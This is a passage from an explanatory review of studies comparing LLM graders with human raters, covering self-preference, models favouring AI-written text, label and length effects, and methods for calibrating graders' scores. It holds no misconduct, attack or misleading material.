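A literature review surveys the research on a topic. In Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared anonymous pairs of reviews on topics they knew. Some reviews were by people, and nine AI systems had written the others. The researchers turned about 3,000 of these judgements into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They then had an LLM, Qwen3-235B, judge a sample of 500 pairs and calculated ratings from its choices. The ratings for overall usefulness were:

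| Source | Experts' rating (rank) | Grader's rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1,669 (1) | 310 (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 (2) | 2,490 (1) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 (3) | 2,096 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 (4) | 1,068 (4) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 (5) | 1,370 (3) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6) | 761 (6) |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 (7) | 923 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8) | 521 (7) |
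| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9) | 251 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10) | 165 (10) |

The experts' ratings imply that a human draft beats one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time, while the grader's ratings imply that it almost never would. The experts preferred the AI draft in 208 of the 904 direct comparisons that had a clear winner. Zhao and colleagues did not test for an interaction, and pairwise choices don't allow a comparison of levels.

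The experts and the grader disagree about order almost entirely over the human drafts. Their rankings of the nine AI systems differ only by two swaps of neighbouring systems, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation falls to 0.64 when the human drafts are included. (The article reports 0.467, perhaps because it uses an expert ranking recalculated from the 500 sampled pairs.) This grader would have been good for ranking AI systems but very bad for comparing them with people. It did exaggerate the distances between sources, placing the highest and lowest 2,325 points apart, compared with 1,269 for the experts.

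Pairs of experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so their judgements were not simply noisy. Qwen agreed with the experts in only 61% of cases, but with a second LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, in 75%. Checking Qwen's verdicts against a second LLM instead of the experts would therefore have made them look more reliable than they were.

The researchers also tried other graders with the same plain prompt. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are clear improvements over Qwen, but they don't show that any of the three graders put the human drafts first. Suppose a grader ranks the nine AI systems perfectly and moves the human drafts from first place to sixth. One source is then off by five places and five sources are off by one, so the rank correlation is

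1 − 6 × (5² + 5 × 1²) / (10 × 99) = 0.82

This is slightly higher than the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only one of the ten sources is human, so the correlation mostly measures how well the grader ranks AI systems. Readers need to see where the human drafts rank.

For both jokes and literature reviews, the graders ranked the AI systems much as people did but misplaced the human work. Graders do not always agree with people about AI systems, however. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, GPT-6 Luna ranked them very differently from the voters.

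### An exam with nearly equal marks for everyone

In the Polish legal exam mentioned earlier, a grader failed to separate AI systems. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the qualifying exam for the chamber that decides public procurement disputes. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on the same case. The official examiners marked the drafts out of 100, and GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria from the examiners' documents.

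| Candidate | Examiners, total | GPT-4o, total | Examiners, construction (of 20) | GPT-4o, construction (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 1 | 15 |

The examiners put Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 29 points below GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o put it only 3 points below. The gap between the highest and lowest candidates was 29 points in the examiners' marks and 5 in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also swapped the top two. Regressing its marks on the examiners' gives a slope of 0.13.

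The level and the spread of the totals changed for different reasons. On the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points, the examiners gave every paper 0 and GPT-4o gave every paper 28. This raised every total by 28 points and did not change the gaps between papers. Most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik came from the construction of the judgment, meaning whether the document had its essential parts. The examiners gave GPT-4.1 18 points and Bielik 1, citing faults such as an incomplete header and missing signatures. GPT-4o gave both 15.

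The examiners scored all three candidates below the pass mark of 50, but GPT-4o's scores would have passed them all comfortably. The examiners also found errors in every paper serious enough to disqualify it regardless of its total.

The study cannot be used to test for an interaction, because each candidate wrote only one paper. The swap at the top is only a 2-point difference and could easily reverse with another case or another run. The loss of a 29-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance, but that result comes from just three papers. The examiners also probably knew that AI systems had written them, since the research team took the exam separately, after the human candidates. Knowing this could have made the examiners stricter with all three papers, but it would not explain why they gave the papers such different marks.

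### A small difference between model families

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found the smallest disagreement. It compared two sources, work people had made with GPT models and work they had made with Claude models. The participants recreated a picture, wrote a message to an employer and invented funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. For each task, three members of the research team checked GPT-5's scoring by rating 54 submissions without knowing which model the participants had used.

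People gave the GPT work an average of 3.52 and the Claude work 3.40, while GPT-5 gave them 3.85 and 3.56. Both rated the GPT work higher, and GPT-5 was only slightly more lenient overall. Unlike most studies of this kind, this one tested the interaction, meaning whether GPT-5's leniency differed between the two sources. The 0.18-point difference mentioned earlier was not significant (p = .07).

How reassuring this is depends on the size of the gap the study is meant to measure. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.10, so the 90% interval for the interaction is roughly 0.02 to 0.34. People's gap was 0.12, and GPT-5's was more than twice that. The published significance levels show that the comparison uses 27 participants' work per family, which gives 80% power only for interactions of about 0.27 or more. The data are compatible both with a grader that treats the families almost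 equally and with one that triples the gap between them.

The uncertainty does little harm to the study's own conclusions. The study was mainly about how a model's description affects users' impressions of it, and it used GPT-5's scores to check whether stronger models or flattering descriptions also led to better work. Both families had the same mix of models and descriptions, so a constant bonus for GPT work would cancel out. A comparison between the families would be less reliable. Across all 162 participants, GPT-5 scored the GPT work 0.15 points higher than the Claude work (p = .006), and a bonus of 0.18 points would be enough to produce that difference.

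Across individual submissions, GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.48 for the Claude work but only 0.18 for the GPT work. With 27 participants in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. By task, the correlation was 0.58 for the pictures, which raters could compare with a target, and below 0.2 for the messages and the acronyms. The human raters also agreed with one another most about the pictures.

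### Persian texts and Korean essays

Two further studies have human and AI writing and human ratings, but they don't show whether a grader reproduces the source gap.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used 100 short literary texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5, all in Persian and from the same collection as the Persian study described at the start. Five people and seven LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated them from 1 to 3 on six qualities. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between people and LLMs separately for each source:

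| Quality | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These values are averages over the seven graders. Each correlation covers only one source, so a constant bonus for AI texts would not change it. Equal values in the two columns therefore don't mean that the graders treat both sources equally. The lower agreement about creativity and emotion in AI texts is only suggestive, because a single correlation based on 100 texts has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over the graders reduces this error little, since all seven are compared with the same human ratings.

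The study also found that small changes to the prompt altered the graders' rankings. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated with its old ones at 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration. For DeepSeek-V3's originality scores, the correlation was 0.64. A source gap measured with a single wording could also change with the wording, although changes that affect both sources equally would cancel out.

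In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked six school pupils' essays and 24 essays by four LLMs. The LLM essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100 and the pupils' essays 53.4. The study had no LLM grader, but one that preferred the LLM essays would have agreed with these readers, so a preference for AI writing is not in itself a sign that a grader departs from human judgement.

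The gap depended heavily on what the readers were marking. Spelling and an appropriate register accounted for 8.2 of the 18.4 points, while the pupils were 3.1 points ahead on the creativity of the content. The gap also shrank from 24.8 points for primary-school essays to 8.6 for high-school essays, although these figures are rough because each level had only two pupils' essays. An LLM grader could match the total gap while reversing the creativity gap, or match the gap for one age group but not for another.

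These essays would be a poor test of a grader on some criteria. The human readers gave the LLM essays full marks for spelling in all 72 cases and for register in 70 of 72. A grader that gave every LLM essay full marks would therefore agree with people almost perfectly on spelling and register, without showing that it could tell the essays apart. The human marks are also a limited reference, because the readers had helped write the marking scheme after learning the sources of an earlier set of essays, and they recorded a guess about each essay's source while marking it.

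### Level, order and spread across the studies

The table lists a study more than once if its graders differed from people in several ways. It includes four comparisons from earlier sections: the drawings, the amateur and LLM stories, the business answers and the counselling sessions. A positive gap means the source named first scored higher.

| What differed | Work and grader | People | Grader | Evidence for an interaction |
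|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Legal exam, GPT-4o | mean 25 of 100 | mean 88 | – |
| Level | Jokes, three LLMs | mean 1.54 of 4 | 2.50 to 3.03 | – |
| Level | Student and chatbot stories, appropriateness, two chatbots | mean 3.85 of 6 | 4.89 | – |
| Level, slightly | Work made with GPT or Claude, GPT-5 | mean 3.46 of 5 | 3.71 | – |
| Order | Literature reviews, Qwen3-235B | human drafts 1st of 10 | 8th of 10 | ratings only |
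| Order | Jokes, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | best human − AI: +0.92 | −0.24 and −0.08 | averages only |
| Order | Drawings, GPT-4o without examples | artists clearly first | no clear lead for artists | significant test |
| Order | Counselling, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | structured − minimal instructions: +0.83 | −0.47 | significant test |
| Spread, smaller | Legal exam, GPT-4o | range 29 points | range 5 | one paper per source |
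| Spread, smaller | Jokes, Gemini 2.5 Pro | best human − AI: +0.92 | +0.13 | averages only |
| Spread, smaller | Student and chatbot stories, originality, two chatbots | human − AI: +0.33 | +0.02 | significant test, few stories |
| Spread, larger | Student and chatbot stories, appropriateness, two chatbots | human − AI: −0.04 | −0.27 | significant test, few stories |
| Spread, larger | Amateur and LLM stories, Llama 3.3 | AI − human, 11 scales: +0.14 | +0.40 | clear on two scales |
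| Spread, larger | Business answers, DeepSeek v4-Pro | range 1.10 | range 1.82 | averages only |
| Spread, perhaps larger | Work made with GPT or Claude, GPT-5 | GPT − Claude: +0.12 | +0.29 | tested, p = .07 |

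## Is the grader biased, or does it value different things?

A rater-by-source interaction shows that people and an LLM grader disagree about the gap between sources, but not which of them is wrong. If people rate artists 1 point above an AI system and a grader rates the two equally, the grader may overrate the AI works, people may underrate them, or each may value different qualities. There are at least four possible explanations, and several can apply at once:

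| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model overrates its own works more than other models overrate them | Have several AI systems both make and grade works |
| Reward for surface features | The grader's scores follow length or polish, whoever made the work | Change only the length or wording of a work |
| Real quality that people overlook | The grader agrees with an independent standard better than people do | Compare both with correct answers or real outcomes |
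| Bias on the human side | People's gap depends on who they think made the works | Tell raters the same thing about every work |

### Self-preference without a measure of quality

Early research on self-preference compared a model's verdicts on its own text with its verdicts on other text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those by other models or people. The models tended to favour their own, most strongly against human summaries. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. As training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better at recognising their own text, their self-preference rose too.

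These comparisons did not include human ratings of quality, and a model that writes better summaries should prefer its own. The researchers partly addressed this by checking whether pairs of models agreed. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries an 80% chance of being better than Llama 2's, then Llama 2, judging by the same standard, would give its own a 20% chance, and the two figures would add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the total was higher. Each model therefore rated its own summaries higher than the other model did, but the total can't show which of them was wrong. It also tells us nothing about human summaries, because no human raters judged the same pairs.

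### Human scores as the anchor

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to hold quality fixed. Nine LLMs answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine LLMs then graded all the answers. The researchers fitted this regression:

grader's score = α + δ(grader) + β(grader) × human score + γ(grader) × own + λ(family) × relative + η(quality) + error

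Here δ is the grader's leniency, and β is how much its score rises for each point in the human score. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Relative" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, such as another Claude model. The η term allows some qualities to score higher than others. Self-preference is γ, the bonus a grader gives its own answers over unrelated models' answers that people scored equally.

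In one of the researchers' simulated examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the grader scores the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If β were 1, γ would be a rater-by-source interaction, with the grader's own answers as one source and unrelated models' answers as the other. Estimating β separately keeps a compressed scale from being mistaken for self-preference.

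The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human scores predicted. GPT and Claude graders also favoured answers from other models in their own families. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models, since most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. A bonus of about 0.02 would be enough to change a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

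Noise in the human scores can produce a false bonus. If the grader's own answers really are better by D points, and the human scores have reliability ρ within each group of answers, the regression adds β × (1 − ρ) × D to γ. With β = 1, D = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, a fair grader would appear to favour its own answers by 0.2 points. The human raters in this study had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28, although all three agreed exactly in 81% of cases.

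The regression also doesn't account for preferences that all LLM graders share. If every grader scored GPT-4o's answers 0.02 higher than humans did, GPT-4o would seem to favour its own answers. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with average scores from LLMs of another family, which would include much of any shared preference. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, so a shared preference probably doesn't explain the whole bonus.

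A more basic weakness of a human anchor is that it assumes people judge every source fairly. If people rate one source 0.3 points lower than it deserves, a fair grader will seem to overrate it by 0.3 points. In this study, a general dislike of AI writing would largely cancel out because LLMs wrote all the answers, but in a comparison of artists with an AI system, it would directly bias the interaction estimate.

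### Tests with correct answers

Some tasks provide a standard that doesn't depend on human taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven LLMs compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers focused on cases where only one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

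- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a model's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is how often a model still votes for itself when only the other answer is correct.

The legitimate ratio and the harmful propensity can both be high. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 such cases and chooses its own answer in 88 of them, and also in 8 of the 10 cases where it is wrong. It was right in 88 of the 96 cases where it chose its own answer, so its legitimate ratio is 92%, and its harmful propensity is 80%. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Stronger models generally had more legitimate self-preference, but when they were wrong, they also chose their own answers more often. Having models write out their reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful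 self-preference.

A model may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one without favouring itself, because it may find the same error convincing in anyone's answer. To account for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much its support fell. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being better than the correct ones, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models'.

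The team applied this control to the designs of four earlier studies, including Panickssery's. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. For open-ended tasks, the team relied on other LLMs to decide which answer was better, so those results also depend on an uncertain measure of quality.

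Stories and drawings have no correct answers, but researchers can still use the same control. They can compare how much a grader overrates its own works with how much it overrates other AI systems' works.

### Models favour AI text, but not mainly their own

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether LLMs choose an item more often when an LLM has described it. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a human description and one from each of five LLMs, and the same five LLMs chose between the human and AI versions without being told who wrote them. A small panel made some of the same choices. The table shows how often the item with the AI description won:

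| Item and writer of the AI description | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People and the LLMs had opposite preferences when the items were products. For papers and films described by GPT-4, both favoured the AI version, but the LLMs did so more often. The human figures are uncertain because the panel had only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item.

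Since the same five models wrote and chose, the data can separate self-preference from a shared taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fitted this model:

share of choices for the AI text = μ + a(writer) + b(chooser) + γ × own + error

The a terms measure how attractive each writer's text is to all five models, and the b terms measure how strongly each chooser favours AI text in general. When every writer is paired with every chooser, γ is the average share when models judged their own text minus the average when they judged another model's. For products, this was 78.8% − 77.5% = 1.3 points. Across all three types of item, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 points, so any self-preference was probably small. By contrast, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points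 more often than people did.

The result depended heavily on the unit of analysis. When Żatuchin treated individual choices as the unit, the self-preference term looked highly significant (z = 3.9). But that test overstated the evidence, because the shares for the 25 combinations of writer and chooser varied far more than chance in the individual choices could explain.

The same calculation works for the Japanese jokes described earlier, since three LLMs both wrote and graded them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the LLMs gave their own jokes an average of 3.03 and one another's 2.97, a difference of about 0.05 points. The interaction between the best human jokes and the AI jokes was 0.79 to 1.16 points, so self-preference can explain very little of it. The study of amateur and LLM stories interpreted its grader's preference as self-preference, but a combined gap between human and AI stories could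 also come from a taste shared by many models.

### Is a preference for AI text a mistake?

LLMs might favour AI-written descriptions because those descriptions are better. Yu (2025) objected in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the human texts may have been less polished and that the models may have responded to style. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers put substantial effort into abstracts. They count the models' preference for AI text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. They acknowledge that this makes their research assistants' preferences the standard.

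Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study without the films. They concluded that the product choices showed bias but called the result for papers inconclusive, because LLMs might simply write better abstracts. That caution still seems reasonable, since people also favoured GPT-4's abstracts.

Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on what the grader is supposed to judge. The models had to choose a product, and an elegant description is poor evidence that a product is good. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider the preference a reasoning error even if the models respond only to style. This argument doesn't apply to stories or poems, because their wording is part of what the grader has to judge.

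### The same documents in AI wording

Having an AI rewrite texts without changing their content tests more directly whether graders favour AI wording. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) took 4,000 pairs of search queries and documents from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools. Human assessors had already rated each document's relevance to its query, and the sample had 1,000 pairs at each of four relevance levels. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every document, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the relevance of both versions.

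The rewritten documents did not receive higher ratings than the originals, and they received slightly more low ones. The team also scored search results in which the documents were sorted by the human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, these results scored 0.883 with the original documents and 0.868 with the rewritten ones for one set of queries, and 0.818 and 0.825 for the other. Neither difference was significant. This is evidence against a general preference for AI text, but it covers only one rewriter and one grader. The team also assumed, based on human checks in an earlier study, that rewriting didn't change relevance.

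Differences between the studies could explain why Laurito and colleagues found a preference and Balog and colleagues did not. Balog and colleagues studied relevance judgments, which depend mainly on content, so style has little room to affect them. Content could vary more between the descriptions that LLMs chose from in the study by Laurito and colleagues. For the films, the LLMs that wrote the summaries received only a title and a year, so their summaries could include different events from the human ones.

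It also matters whether the grader chooses between texts or scores them. When two descriptions present the same product, a grader can choose the AI version most of the time even if the gap in scores is negligible. Suppose AI wording adds 0.02 points to a grader's unrounded score, and other differences between the two texts have a standard deviation of 0.02 points. The grader will choose the AI version 84% of the time, but that version's average score will be only 0.02 points higher.

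The search study found a large disagreement between people and LLM graders when the sources were ranking systems instead of writers. For the first set of queries, results sorted by people's own ratings scored 0.892 under the human ratings, and the best LLM-based ranker scored 0.747. Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed this order, with scores of 0.864 and 0.947. AI wording can't be the cause, because all the documents were the originals. The LLMs may share an idea of relevance that differs from people's.

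Balog and colleagues call this a bias, but the comparison favours the human side by design. Documents sorted by human ratings always get the best possible score from those same ratings, even when some are wrong. An LLM that correctly disagreed with some of the ratings would also give that ordering a lower score. The paper cites research at Microsoft in which LLM ratings matched feedback from real searchers better than outside human assessors' ratings did. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a grader notices real quality that people overlook. It shows that human assessors are not always the better standard, though not that the LLMs were right in the reversed comparison.

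### Style and labels

If style causes self-preference, removing style should remove the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested this by having ten LLMs judge sets of story requirements that models had chosen from a shared list. Each model's choices still had a recognisable pattern, but no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the sets weren't labelled by source. Labels alone brought it back, because the models raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another's, regardless of the true source.

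Żatuchin cites two further findings that point to style. LLM graders gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and rewriting two answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and text by similar models may be too. LLM graders could therefore share a preference for AI writing even if no model identifies its own work.

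Labels can also shift LLM graders' scores in the opposite direction. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), LLM graders scored texts higher under human names than under the names of LLMs. In an unblinded test, a penalty for AI labels could therefore mask a preference for AI style.

### Adding length as a covariate

When researchers can't rewrite the works, they can add a surface feature to the regression as a covariate. Suppose people and a grader score six stories, and the last column shows how much higher the grader's score is:

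| Story | Source | Words | Grader − people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 300 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Human | 400 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Human | 500 | +0.1 |
| 4 | AI | 500 | +0.3 |
| 5 | AI | 600 | +0.5 |
| 6 | AI | 700 | +0.7 |

The average difference is −0.1 for the human stories and +0.5 for the AI stories, so the grader's scores favour AI by 0.6 points more than people's scores do. Within each source, the difference rises by 0.2 points per 100 words. The AI stories are 200 words longer on average, so length accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 points. In a regression of the difference on source and length, the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. The two 500-word stories, with differences of 0.1 and 0.3, are also 0.2 points apart.

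The smaller interaction shows that two thirds of the disagreement is associated with length. Length may not be the cause, since longer stories may also have more detail or fuller plots. To test length itself, the researcher could add filler to some stories and trim others without changing the plot.

The result also doesn't show whether the grader or the human raters are wrong. The grader may reward length, or the raters may get bored and mark long stories down. Regressing each set of scores on length separately would show which scores change with length, but not how much length should count.

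The grader is still not a good substitute for people, because the adjusted figure of 0.2 points applies only when the human and AI stories being compared are of equal length. A study that used the grader's scores for these stories would misstate the source gap by 0.6 points.

Adding length as a covariate also makes the estimate less precise when length is strongly correlated with source. In this example, human and AI stories overlap in length only at 500 words. With the same noise in the scores, the interaction's standard error would be about 1.6 times as large as without the covariate. The interaction can therefore stop being significant without having shrunk.

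Length doesn't always explain why LLM and human graders disagree. In *Play Favorites*, LLM graders gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates of self-preference.

### What people believe about the maker

Hiding the source doesn't stop people from guessing it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or by AI. AI had made 26 of the pictures. Afterwards, 9,152 of the people named a favourite that they had also judged. They believed a human had made their favourite in 76.6% of cases, while other people believed this about the same pictures in 54.6% of cases.

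People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for each person's general tendency and each picture's appearance. The association was almost the same for AI pictures (21.8 points) and human ones (22.4). It was strongest among people with the most negative opinion of AI art (24.8) and weakest among those with the most positive (16.6).

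The researchers found a similar pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry data, where people rated each poem before guessing its author. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated poems they thought were written by humans 0.89 points higher than those they thought were written by AI. Telling other participants that the poems came from named poets instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points.

The researchers give four possible explanations for the association between enjoying a work and believing that a person made it. The belief may increase people's enjoyment, or they may treat their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. A quality such as apparent intention may increase both, or people may want their answers to be consistent. Asking for the ratings first doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reader can form a suspicion before giving a rating.

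If people's beliefs about who made a work affect their ratings, the effect on the gap between sources depends on how well people can tell the sources apart. In the picture test, people judged 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI pictures to be human-made. If pictures believed to be human-made were rated 0.81 points higher, as with the poem labels, this would add about 0.21 × 0.81 = 0.17 points to the human pictures' lead. For the poems, the same effect would favour AI by about 0.05 points, a small part of the AI poems' 1.12-point lead, since people judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones to be human-written. In the drawing study, the AI drawings tested in the side experiment passed for human work, so guesses about the maker are unlikely to explain why people preferred the artists' drawings.

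Researchers can ask raters to guess who made each work, but adding those guesses to the regression can remove real differences in quality. Suppose artists' works are better and people take good works to be human-made. A comparison limited to works that people believed were human-made would then include most of the artists' works but only the AI system's best, so the quality gap would shrink.

A better approach is to give every work the same label, human for one group of raters and AI for another, as Porter and Machery did. If participants believe the label, guesses about who made a work can't create a gap between the sources within either group. Researchers could then compare each group's gap with that of a grader given the same label. If the difference between the two gaps stayed about the same size under both labels, beliefs about the maker would be unlikely to explain it.

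## Can an LLM grader be corrected to match the human pattern?

A researcher who has human ratings for some of the works can use them to correct a grader's scores, even without knowing why the grader disagrees with people. Different corrections fix different problems:

| Correction | Level | Spread | Order | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to every score | yes | no | no | a sample of works |
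| Stretch or shrink all scores in a straight line | yes | sometimes | no | a sample of works |
| Add a separate constant for each source | yes | yes | yes | a sample from every source |

For grader A, one of the three invented graders from the first section, subtracting 1 from every score makes its means equal to people's. Grader B gives the three sources 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8 where people give 5, 4 and 3, so multiplying each score's distance from 4 by five gives the human means. Grader C gives 3, 4 and 5, and adding a constant or stretching the scores can't put the artists first. Subtracting every score from 8 would, but it would also reverse the ranking of the works within each source.

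Adding a separate constant to each source's scores, +2 for artists and −2 for the AI system, does fix grader C. But the researcher can find these constants only by having people rate works from each source, and those ratings already show the human gap. The researcher also can't apply the constants to a new AI system whose work nobody has rated.

### Matching averages and spreads

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new grader on a set of human-scored conversations, then rescaling its scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. This makes scores from different graders easier to compare, but it may not correct the gap between sources. Suppose grader B's scores and people's scores both have a standard deviation of 1 point within each source. Matching the overall standard deviation then widens grader B's gap between artists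 and the AI system from 0.4 to only 0.51 points, while people's gap is 2. The method restores the full gap only if grader B's scores also vary a fifth as much as people's within each source.

Matching may have no effect on a grader that reverses the sources. The hypothetical grader with a gap of −0.6 instead of +0.6 had the same overall mean and standard deviation as people, so matching would not change its scores.

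Regression can shrink a gap that was already correct. The hypothetical grader with the right level and the right gap of 0.6 had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores. A regression that predicts human scores from its scores would have a slope of 0.63, which would reduce the gap to 0.38. The regression pulls every score towards the average because this reduces the error for individual works.

Mean scores from only two sources aren't enough to determine which correction is appropriate. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM grader and one human rater compared program code before and after an LLM had improved it. Both preferred the improved version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the versions' mean scores was 2.8 times as large for the grader. Dividing the grader's gap by 2.8 would make it match the human's, whether the grader spreads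 all its scores more widely or penalizes the unimproved code. Both explanations fit the means, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The slope of the grader's scores against the human's within each source would help to tell which is right.

### What calibration did for 12 essay graders

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 LLMs mark 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Sunkavalli registered the main tests before collecting the data and added the calibration tests later.

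On the Portuguese essays, which were marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below. The LLMs' correlations with human marks hardly differed, ranging from .47 to .56. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe LLMs was 15% to 33% of the mark range, compared with about 1% between two trained human raters.

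Sunkavalli then used anchor essays, which already had human marks, to correct each grader, and measured the remaining error on other essays. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points, averaged over the graders:

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| One constant per grader | 10 | 167 |
| One constant per grader | 30 | 162 |
| One constant per grader | 100 | 160 |
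| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of marks | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays provided most of the benefit of a constant correction, but a large error remained because the graders still disagreed with people about individual essays. The study equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, so one standard deviation is about 180 points, which is also the error that would result from giving every essay the average human mark. The uncorrected graders had a larger error than that on average, and the best correction brought the error only moderately below it.

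Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for matching the whole distribution to overfitting, but giving the grader's marks the same spread as people's would produce about this much error even without overfitting. If both sets of marks have the same mean and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is r, the error is σ√(2(1 − r)), or 177 for σ = 180 and the graders' average correlation of .515. A regression would have an error of σ√(1 − r²), or 154, which matches the result for the straight-line correction. That correction was therefore very likely a regression, which would leave the grader's marks with only about half the spread of people's. Choosing the correction with the smallest error could thus mean choosing the one that compresses the gaps between sources.

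Calibration did help somewhat with pass marks. Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap graders, wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Correcting its scores with a constant based on 100 anchor essays reduced this to 10%, but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%.

A single constant correction may also be wrong for essays of different quality. In two of the four sets of English essays, the graders became stricter relative to human raters as quality rose. Another set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A grader whose strictness varies with quality can misjudge the gap between a strong and a weak source without favouring either.

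One or two runs per essay were enough to give stable marks (a reliability of .80), but repeating the runs didn't make the marks accurate. Even with three runs, the best LLM beat a second trained rater at matching the first one's marks in only one of the four English sets. Students wrote all the essays, so the study doesn't show how the corrections affect a gap between sources.

### Correcting for features of the works

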